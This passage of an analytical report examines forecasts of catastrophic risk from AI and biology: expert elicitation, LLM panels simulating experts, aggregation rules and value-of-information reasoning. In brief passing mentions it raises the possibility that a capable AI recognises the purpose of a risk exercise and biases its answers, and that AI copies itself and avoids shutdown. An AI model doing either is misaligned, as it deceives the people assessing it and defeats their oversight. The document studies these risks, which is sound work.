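Karger's main reply is that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. Speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it is very hard to find anyone who states the probability they are starting from. With published estimates, a critic can at least say which figure is wrong and by how much.

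Scouras describes how American presidents invoked the danger that deterrence might fail to justify very different policies. Ronald Reagan used it to argue for missile defence, George W. Bush for striking first against hostile states and terrorists, and Barack Obama for a world without nuclear weapons. None of these arguments rested on an explicit analysis of how likely nuclear war was. But an estimate would not have settled their disagreement, because they differed over how to reduce the risk as well as how large it was.

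The claim that every decision implies a probability is true in a limited sense. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage. It pays for itself if the annual risk is above 0.04%, because half of 0.04% of $1 trillion is $200 million. A government that adopts the safeguard on these grounds acts as if the risk were above 0.04%, but it need not have a particular figure in mind. The median estimate in the survey by Parry and colleagues was 0.3%, so most respondents should support the safeguard. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and should oppose it.

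If the safeguard cost only $20 million, the threshold would be 0.004%, and even most of the sceptics' figures might justify it. Whether to trust the estimates therefore matters most for expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably argue that cheap, broadly useful measures don't need a probability of extinction to justify them, and that the probability is too unreliable to justify expensive ones.

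Scouras has a different objection to this kind of calculation. Multiplying likelihood by consequences gives the same result for a small chance of a full nuclear war as for a larger chance of a single terrorist bomb, but a government might want to treat the two very differently. Scouras still thinks the question is worth studying because the work can yield insights for policy even if it never produces a precise probability.

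Another reply is that forecasts can be scored on parts of the question, such as the results of tests and laboratory trials. This helps, but in the tournament, near-term accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-term risk. A good record on the parts is therefore not enough to show that the final probability is accurate.

The best reply may be that estimates of relative change are more reliable than estimates of absolute risk, as in the biological survey's comparison of risks with and without safeguards. But the experiment on formats reveals a further weakness, because ratios are reliable only if the format distorts both answers by about the same factor. Suppose someone believes that a new AI capability would raise a risk from 0.01% to 0.1%. If they round both figures up to 1%, the tenfold increase disappears. If they round up only the smaller figure, the risk appears to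 fall. This is another reason to ask in more than one way.

Karger also compares estimates of catastrophe with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison supports tracking how beliefs change over time. It gives less reason to trust the probabilities themselves, because governments publish inflation figures every month and inflation forecasters, unlike forecasters of catastrophe, soon discover their errors.

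The two sides come close to agreeing that policymakers need reasons as well as forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasting shouldn't be the only approach to these problems, and that a policymaker will find it hard to act on an unexplained number from a group of strangers. American intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts that proved accurate but did not build them into their reports, partly because officials wanted reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, demanding that governments justify their policies.

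In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a reference class nor a precise model, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask its panel about catastrophe, but in 2026 it asked for separate estimates under slow and rapid progress, which makes the figures easier to interpret but no easier to check.

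Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody should write a rule that takes effect when a panel's estimate passes a threshold such as 1%, since a change of format could move the estimate past that threshold. Their argument is weaker against using the estimates, as Karger advises, to find out whether a decision depends on them. If a safeguard is worth its cost at both 0.03% and 3%, the government can adopt it without knowing which estimate is right.

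### Scoring without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for its long-range questions, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Whether it encourages honest forecasts depends on what each forecaster believes about the others. Suppose Anna has studied the evidence, thinks that a risk is about 0.5%, and has to predict the median answer of a group of careful forecasters whom she cannot contact. If she expects them to study the same evidence and reason well, her best prediction of their median is also about 0.5%. The other group, in turn, has to predict the median answer of Anna's group. As long as each group expects the other to aim for the truth, both do best by aiming for it too, and extra research improves their scores because it helps them predict what the other group will find.

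The incentive fails if Anna thinks she knows something the others have missed. If she has found a flaw in a widely cited paper and now believes the risk is 0.05%, she still earns more by answering 0.5%. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting the groups share evidence before they answer, but this makes the groups less independent.

A shared error is worse, because reciprocal scoring rewards it. If Lugar had paid the experts to predict one another's twenty-year answers to his question about new nuclear states, someone who said six would have matched the median exactly. Someone who said one would have been right about the number of new states, but would have missed the median by five and earned little. The experts would have been paid in 2005 and had no reason to reconsider, whereas with an ordinary scoring rule they would at least have learned of their mistake in 2025.

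The tournament left open whether people who predict others' forecasts well are also accurate about events decades away. A later study of nuclear war, Open Nuclear Network (2024), surveyed nuclear specialists and superforecasters and examined reciprocal scores among the factors that might influence their forecasts. This use is more modest than paying people according to their scores, and probably safer.

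The panel's question about slow and rapid progress relies on a related idea, since the panelists themselves will vote on the answer in 2030. By then they will have seen what happened, so a belief they shared in 2025 can still prove wrong. This method works for events that are hard to define but easy to recognise afterwards, though it does not help with an epidemic that never happens.

An analyst can check whether an expert's answers are consistent without knowing the outcome or consulting other experts. If an expert gives a 15% chance of an attack within five years and expects the risk to stay the same, the ten-year figure should be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. The median answer to Lugar's chemical question was 15% for both periods, as if the second five years carried no risk. The medians may come from different people, so this doesn't prove that any one expert was inconsistent. Booker and colleagues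 point out that an analyst could have checked this if Lugar had published each person's answers together under a code letter. An organiser who found such a contradiction during the study could ask the expert to resolve it. Passing the check doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since an expert can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred on every question.

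## Language models as members of the expert panel

Expert panels are slow. Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and cyberattacks to do it. SaferAI's nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates. AI systems also change every few months, so a finished study is soon out of date, and organisers seldom have the money to reconvene the panel. Researchers have therefore tried LLM panels, in which instances of a language model play different experts and answer the questions in place of people.

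### How Scalable Delphi works

In Scalable Delphi, Lorenz and Fritz automate the whole procedure. For questions about cyberattacks, they instruct five instances of a model to answer as a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each instance receives the same evidence and privately gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. Another instance, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures without attributing them to anyone. The panelists then confirm or revise their answers, and the analyst takes the mean, or the median if the answers are skewed.

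Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, so an analyst can rerun a study whenever new evidence appears. The analyst can also remove one piece of evidence and rerun the study to see how much the estimate depended on it. Human experts can't do this because they can't forget what they have read.

### Predicting known scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on numbers they could check. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's score, and asked the panel to estimate it from descriptions and scores of the other systems. The benchmarks were Cybench, BountyBench (real flaws for which companies had paid rewards) and CyberGym (known flaws in open-source software). For the two frontier models they used as panelists, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, estimated and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1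 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

Memory probably doesn't explain this. When the researchers asked the models to recall Cybench scores without seeing any others, the errors were about three to four times as large.

Even the highest correlations somewhat overstate how good the estimates are. BountyBench includes both finding flaws, at which nearly every system scored close to zero, and repairing them, at which some scored 90%. Knowing that repairing is easier is therefore enough to produce a high correlation across the whole benchmark. Within a single type of task, the correlation was only 0.71.

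The panels also responded to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the other two. The negative figures are less bad than they look, because uninformed guessing can produce a negative correlation. Someone with no information might guess the average of the visible scores, and hiding a high score lowers that average, so the guess tends to be low when the hidden score is high.

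With the names restored, one panelist placed a system at about 30% because it seemed weaker than one that had scored 38% and stronger than one that had scored 22.5%. This reasoning is sensible, but it requires similar systems on either side. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Panels on catastrophic risk have the same problem whenever a developer finishes a model more capable than the existing ones.

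The stated ranges were much less reliable than the estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The models were told to give plausible ranges, not ranges at a fixed level of confidence, so there is no exact target for these figures. But ranges that miss the true value more than half the time are not much use for planning. Human experts also give ranges that are too narrow, so replacing them with language models doesn't remove that problem.

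The checks on known scores used only one round of answers. They show that the models can make good estimates from a well-chosen briefing, but not whether the mediator's summary and the second round make those estimates more accurate.

### Agreement with human panels

For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared LLM panels with human experts. In SaferAI's malware pilot, two groups of experts had given estimates that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were on average only five points from those of Group A, the more worried group, so they must have been at least 11 points from Group B's. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from Group A's, and mostly higher. An LLM panel can therefore agree closely with one group of experts and disagree with another, and nobody knows which group was right.

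On one problem, the models estimated the attackers' chance of success at 51% to 61%, while the human groups estimated 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the problem's long solving time exaggerated its technical difficulty. The models may have treated the solving time as an accurate measure of that difficulty.

In the ransomware study, the LLM panels' estimates were mostly close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI considered. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

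| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

The two models' totals differ almost 19-fold. The written reasons from both panels include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they don't explain the gap. The panels differed on how much growth those limits would allow.

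Distant extrapolations caused similar problems when Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. This shows how easily an analyst can update an assessment, but not whether the update was the right size.

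### Five roles, one model

Assigning the panelists different roles had little effect on their estimates. On the ransomware questions, first-round answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In the malware study, replacing all five specialists with identical superforecasters changed the average estimates by only two or three points.

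Averaging reduces only the errors that panelists don't share. Suppose each answer contains an error from the model, with a standard deviation of four points, and an independent error from the role it is assigned, with a standard deviation of two. One answer then has a typical error of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points. Averaging five roles on one model reduces this only to √(4² + 2²/5), or about 4.1 points. Averaging answers from five different models would reduce it to 2.0 points if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because developers train their models on much of the same text, but several models should still be better than several roles on one model.

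Close agreement within an LLM panel is weak evidence that the answer is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between different models, rather than from the spread of the final answers.

### The ransom question

One disagreement between the LLM panels and the human experts came from the wording of a question that asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. According to the briefing, victims pay in 30% of cases, and those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The human experts answered with the amount a paying victim loses. In each LLM panel, four of the five instances multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

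The right reading depends on the rest of the risk model. If an earlier step already includes the chance that the victim pays, starting from $165,000 counts that chance twice. If no step does, $550,000 is more than three times too high. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask for the amount conditional on payment and ran it again. For the least capable AI, every first-round estimate then fell within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's panel stayed close to the human median at every level of capability, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times that median at the highest level.

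The second round made the original problem worse. The one Claude instance that started from $550,000 first answered $575,000, learned from the summary that it was an outlier, and cut its estimate to $275,000. Dalkey's students moved towards the median in the same way. The Claude panel's written reasons never mentioned the $165,000 figure, which appeared only in the longer reasoning the model generated before answering. Organisers who saved only the written reasons would not have found the cause.

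Running an LLM panel before a human one seems worthwhile, if only to catch possible ambiguities before taking up experts' time. In both panels, one first-round answer was about three times as high as the other four, which would have alerted the organisers to a possible ambiguity.

### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues had already used simulated experts for the eight cyberattack scenarios that their human panel did not cover. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles and used a single round, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates. To check the method, they also ran it on the ransomware scenario that nine human experts had assessed.

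The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities, the gap in total risk was larger, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

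Lorenz and Fritz studied the same scenario and compared their panels with the same nine people, but Claude Opus 4.1 gave far higher counts than the humans did. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model or the instructions, so scaling up the simulated estimates to correct for the error in one set-up could make another less accurate.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. The human estimates of total risk had longer tails when the assumed AI was more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems. The simulated estimates did not show this pattern. The simulated experts sometimes even estimated a lower uplift for an AI that could solve harder problems, although the instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too.

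Narrow ranges can distort the expected loss as well as the uncertainty. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the most likely one. Suppose the baseline number of attacks runs from 10 to 1,000, with 50 the most likely. The mean is about 202. A simulated expert then judges that AI raises the most likely number to 60, but gives a range of only 30 to 100. The mean falls to about 62, so AI appears to cut attacks by more than two-thirds even though the expert expected an increase.

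Murray and colleagues think this effect contributed to two odd results: current AI seemed to reduce the risk from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had also argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder attackers. The human panel assessed neither scenario, so there is no way to tell how much of the reduction came from that argument and how much from the narrow ranges.

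### Language models against superforecasters

The accuracy of language models is easier to judge on questions about real events. The Forecasting Research Institute uses ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters on such questions. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, and the institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which the institute published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

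Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the humans and the AI systems answered different questions and the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many of the questions also reward access to data more than judgment, and with so many systems competing, one may come out ahead by luck. If each of 20 slightly inferior systems had an independent 5% chance of beating the superforecasters, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

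Contests in which people and bots answer the same questions avoid the problem of old forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026, Metaculus put their lead at 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included a small lead for the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead then shrank to 0.26 points, which is far from statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

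In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers language models close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete.

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But these systems search for current information, and some combine several models, so five instances of one model reading a briefing may not be as accurate. Adding more forecasters doesn't guarantee a better result. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots, the team trailed the professionals by 12 points.

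### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Most of the estimates in a risk model are conditional forecasts, and language models have a weaker record on those. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly less accurate on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is testing causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

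An LLM panel may also share human experts' tendency to underestimate how soon a dangerous AI capability will arrive. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. AI had solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics by November.

An LLM panel that agrees with human experts may also share their mistakes. The experts' median forecast of how many novices with AI would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial was wrong by a factor of five, and an LLM panel that matched it would have passed a test of agreement with experts while being just as wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy if the models learned about the subject from those experts' publications.

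Researchers could use that trial for a better test by giving the human forecasters' briefing to models trained before the results came out, then comparing both sets of forecasts with what happened. A single trial wouldn't settle much, but it would test the ability to predict practical effects on people, which is closer to the purpose of a risk model than predicting a benchmark score.

Jackson and colleagues report that specialists at the 2026 workshop on risk modelling were divided over simulated experts. Some distrusted the method because it is new and lacks validation, but there was also a strong desire to test it because suitable human experts are so scarce. Jackson and colleagues also point out that it would be circular for developers to use language models to estimate the danger of language models, and that a more capable system might recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias its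 answers.

Developers already have a more ordinary conflict of interest. If one model's estimate is 27 criminal groups and another's is 175, a developer that wants a low estimate can choose the first. Regulators who accept such estimates should therefore require developers to name the models and instructions in advance and to include competitors' models.

Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to trust simulated experts less than human ones, even when the simulated experts are as accurate. They suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight. SaferAI did this by having one cybersecurity specialist check all the simulated estimates for implausible values. But a reviewer who sees the model's estimate first may anchor on it, so it would be safer to have specialists estimate a random sample of the quantities before seeing the model's answers, with extra attention to counts and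 to capabilities that no existing system has.

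## Using expert disagreement to set assessment priorities

The organisers of a panel, whether of people or language models, usually combine its answers into one figure. When the answers differ as widely as they do for AI-enabled catastrophes, the choice of combining rule can change that figure almost tenfold.

### Three ways to combine five estimates

Suppose five experts estimate the annual risk of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, and their answers are 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. This spread is realistic because in the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

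| Rule | Combined risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 300 |
| Mean | 2.27% | 2,270 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.24% | 240 |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a probability of 10% becomes odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111.

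The choice of aggregation rule can change what a government does. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion a year and would halve the risk. At $8.75 million per life, the figure Righetti uses, the lives it saves are worth about $9.9 billion a year under the mean, $1.3 billion under the median and $1.1 billion under the geometric mean of odds, so the government should buy it only under the mean.

Almost nine-tenths of that mean comes from the one expert who answered 10%. The mean is still correct if one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which. If two engineers inspect a bridge and one sees a 20% chance that it will collapse today while the other sees one chance in a trillion, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is about one in two million. Most people would stay off the bridge, which fits the mean better. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean with the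 example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. Murray and colleagues also use the mean, in effect, when they simulate losses by drawing one expert at a time.

The geometric mean of odds suits situations in which every expert has part of the evidence and none is simply right. It also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the experts' answers before or after they update on new evidence. If the five experts learn something that multiplies everyone's odds by ten, the geometric mean rises to 2.4% either way, while the arithmetic mean comes to 19% if the analyst combines first and 13% if the experts update first. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the 13% figure is wrong because the news also made the alarmed experts more credible, so the experts should no longer have equal weight.

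On large sets of ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to beat both the mean and the median. But few of those questions involved probabilities as small as 0.005%, where one very low answer can badly distort the geometric mean. If the most sceptical expert had answered 0.00005% instead, the geometric mean would have fallen from 0.24% to about 0.1%, while the mean would hardly have changed. An answer of zero brings the combined figure to zero, whatever the others answer. Experts who casually type extra zeros can therefore distort the geometric mean as much as experts who round up to 10% can distort the mean.

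The median is safe from both kinds of carelessness, but it is also insensitive to well-founded extreme answers. If the expert at 10% found alarming new evidence and moved to 50%, the median would still be 0.3%. Performance weights would help if organisers had seed questions that measured the right skill, but for these harms they mostly don't. It seems best for organisers to choose a rule before they see the answers, publish the result under at least one other rule as well, and publish the individual answers so that readers can apply other rules themselves.

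When experts disagree, combining their estimates into a single figure may not be worthwhile. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, and Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, discuss this problem in climate research, where experts can hold incompatible theories of how the climate works. The share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that it is true, since it depends partly on whom the organisers invited. Averaging can also produce a belief that nobody holds. If half a panel is nearly sure that a known virus design could cause an epidemic and half is nearly sure that no known design could, the average is about 50%, and a policy designed for a 50% chance may suit neither case. The alternative is to repeat the analysis with each expert's view and see whether the recommended decision changes. *Four Common Simplifications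 of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, gives the same advice and says wide differences between experts can be useful because they can reveal distinct schools of thought.

### Why the experts disagree

Before choosing a rule, organisers should find out what caused the disagreement, because some of it may be easy to remove. Disagreement is easiest to fix when experts have read the question differently. Organisers can then rewrite the question and ask it again, which is necessary because no aggregation rule can correct for experts answering different questions. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts warned that misunderstood questions might have influenced the results. They also wanted to be able to answer "I don't know" or "out of my expertise", but the form offered only "very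 low confidence".

Experts may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for its own assessments, requires a well-defined question, a review of the available evidence and a record of each expert's reasons. Briefing all the experts on the same evidence and then asking for a second estimate should narrow this kind of disagreement, as may have happened when forecasters saw the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. This works less well if some experts rely on classified reports or on biological details that the organisers don't want to circulate.

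Some experts agree on the facts but have different models of how harm arises. SaferAI's two groups disagreed in this way about whether skill at competition problems carries over to real attacks. More discussion may only produce a compromise that neither side believes. Organisers should instead look for a test whose result the two sides would predict differently, and keep their estimates separate until somebody has run it.

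The disagreements hardest to resolve come from different prior views. Suppose one expert starts at 0.01% and another at 10%, and both accept evidence that multiplies the odds by five. They move to 0.05% and 36%, and their odds are still more than a thousand times apart. Each can explain which past events they based their starting estimate on, and this may expose a poor comparison. If both comparisons are reasonable, it is useful to find out whether the two experts would recommend different decisions.

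Asking experts for the factors behind their estimates helps to locate their disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a successful attack at 0.05% and another puts it at 1%. The first expects 0.01 attempts a year with a 5% chance of success, and the second expects 0.02 attempts with a 50% chance. Their estimates differ by a factor of two for attempts and ten for the chance of success, so a study of how often people attempt attacks would not resolve most of their disagreement.

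### Searching for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) examines the causes of a much wider disagreement. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Its 22 participants spent eight weeks in spring 2023 reading background material, making forecasts and arguing in writing and on video calls. The concerned group consisted of 11 domain experts recruited through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

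Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to the small drop in the concerned group. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to policymakers and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

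The gap between the sceptics and the concerned participants doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. It doesn't seem to come from lack of effort either, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants proposed possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have answers by 2030. For each one, they estimated the probability of each answer and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if they learned it. The institute then calculated how much the answer would change each person's forecast on average (the question's value of information) and how much it would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts (its value of discrimination). In one example, a participant who forecasts a 25% chance of catastrophe gives a 20% chance to a finding that would lower the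 forecast to 6.2%. Without that finding, the forecast would rise to 29.7%. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as this. The institute estimates that such a question would give them 5% to 10% of the information they would get from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe happens.

Questions that changed individuals' estimates did little to reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

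Such questions are hard to find for a mathematical reason. Before learning an answer, consistent forecasters cannot expect to revise their estimates in a particular direction, or they would already have done so. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% would rise to 26% after a "yes" and fall to 14% after a "no", and thinks the two equally likely. A sceptic at 0.1% gives "yes" only a 10% chance, and would rise to 0.55% after a "yes" and fall to 0.05% after a "no". A "yes" would widen the gap between them from 19.9 points to 25.5, and a "no" would narrow it to 14. If the true chance of "yes" is 30%, midway between their estimates, the average gap afterwards is 17.4 points. If they had agreed on the chance of "yes", and had been right, the average gap would have stayed at 19.9 points. Learning the answer to a question narrows the gap on average only when the two sides expect different answers,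 and these participants expected much the same from the next few years.

The two groups disagreed much more about later decades. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently expected serious trouble, but much later than the concerned group did.

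The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants had in mind the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI seeking power. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Research that resolved one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's views. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds, though laboratory research cannot test for this.

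The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided AI experts are in general. The lack of convergence is more informative, though there were only 22 participants and many of their questions won't have answers until 2030.

The study also left open how the cruxes relate to one another. Someone who learns that an AI system can copy itself may care less about a second finding that it can earn money, because the two are likely to occur together. The institute's companion project on conditional trees addresses this by building a tree of conditional probabilities from AI experts' forecasts, chosen to be as informative as possible about AI risk. In an invented example, experts give a 30% chance that an evaluator will find a dangerous capability by 2028. They put the later risk of a catastrophe at 2% if this happens and 0.1% if it doesn't,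 for an overall risk of 0.67%. They also estimate that government licensing would lower the risk from 3% to 0.5% after a dangerous finding, but would make almost no difference without one. The organisers would therefore ask about licensing mainly on the branch where the capability is found. They have to be selective, because ten yes-or-no questions asked on every branch would create 1,024 endpoints.

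### Deciding what to test first

A government can act while experts disagree, so how much a test narrows their disagreement is only a rough guide to the test's value. In decision analysis, the value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when a decision-maker chooses after seeing the evidence instead of before. That value is zero if every possible test result would lead to the same choice.

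Suppose a government can afford one study, on either AI-enabled cybercrime or an AI-enabled epidemic. For each risk, it could also buy a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the expected damage. Half the cyber experts expect damage of $5 billion a year and half expect $20 billion. The safeguard saves at least $2.5 billion a year by either estimate, so the government should buy it without a study.

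The epidemic would do $1 trillion in damage, and the safeguard would halve its risk for $1 billion a year. Half the experts put the annual risk at 0.005% and half at 1%, so the expected annual damage is either $50 million or $10 billion. The safeguard would lose a net $975 million a year if the lower figure is right and gain a net $4 billion if the higher one is. A government that considers the two equally likely should buy it. But a study that revealed the right figure would be worth up to about $488 million a year, because there is a 50% chance it would show that the safeguard isn't worth buying, which would save the government $975 million.

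Ranking the risks by either expected harm or uncertainty would have sent the money to cybercrime. The average estimate of harm is $12.5 billion for cybercrime and $5 billion for the epidemic. The cybercrime estimates are $15 billion apart, and the epidemic estimates are slightly less than $10 billion apart.

The study also has to be accurate enough to change the government's decision. If it identified the right figure only 80% of the time, a reassuring result would still leave a 20% chance of the higher risk. The safeguard's expected net gain would then be $20 million (20% of $4 billion minus 80% of $975 million), so the government would buy it whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing. At 90% accuracy, a reassuring result would justify doing without the safeguard, and the study would be worth about $239 million a year. A small trial that will probably miss a doubling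 of the risk can easily be a poor purchase, even when its subject is important.

In health economics, analysts already use elicitation for this purpose. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* explains that experts' distributions can help identify what kind of study to run next and how many patients to include. It adds that most of the literature on elicitation covers single values without uncertainty, which are no use for this calculation. Overconfident experts also make further research look less valuable than it is. If the panel in the example had given the higher epidemic figure a 95% chance instead of 50%, even a perfect study would have seemed worth only $49 million.

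Murray and colleagues propose two ways to set priorities with a risk model. Analysts can find the factor whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, or the factor where disagreement between experts most affects the estimate. Murray and colleagues expect quantities, such as the number of attackers, to rank above probabilities at first, because quantities have no upper limit. These methods are a sensible way to list possible studies. The government should then remove any study whose result wouldn't change its actions.

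Ranking by expected harm is more useful for dividing money among safeguards, but the order can depend on the aggregation rule. If all the experts agreed that another disaster had a 0.5% annual chance of killing 100,000 people, its expected toll would be 500 deaths a year. The epidemic in the five-expert example would rank above it under the mean and below it under the other two rules.

### Acting without agreement

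Some decisions are the same under every estimate. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Robust choice applies this idea systematically by looking for an action that has acceptable results under each expert's view.

The table applies it to the five experts, assuming the epidemic would do $1 trillion in damage. Each entry is the annual cost of a safeguard plus the expected damage that remains, in millions of dollars.

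| | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50 | 500 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cheap: $50 million, halves the risk | 75 | 300 | 1,550 | 5,050 | 50,050 |
| Expensive: $2 billion, cuts the risk by 90% | 2,005 | 2,050 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The cheap safeguard is a robust choice because four of the five experts should prefer it to doing nothing, and by the fifth expert's estimate it wastes only $25 million a year. The expensive safeguard is better than the cheap one only by the estimates of the two most worried experts, and the choice between the safeguards depends on whether the annual risk is above about 0.5%. A study is therefore worth considering if it could move experts' estimates from one side of 0.5% to the other, but establishing whether the risk is 0.005% or 0.05% wouldn't help.

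A stricter form of robust choice picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best option under the same estimate. The cheap safeguard's worst-case regret is about $38 billion, under the 10% estimate, and the expensive one's is about $2 billion, under the 0.005% estimate, so this rule favours the expensive one. But without the expert who answered 10%, the two safeguards have almost the same worst-case regret. An activist or a lobbyist could therefore swing the result by giving an extreme answer, so organisers who use this rule have to decide whose views count as reasonable.

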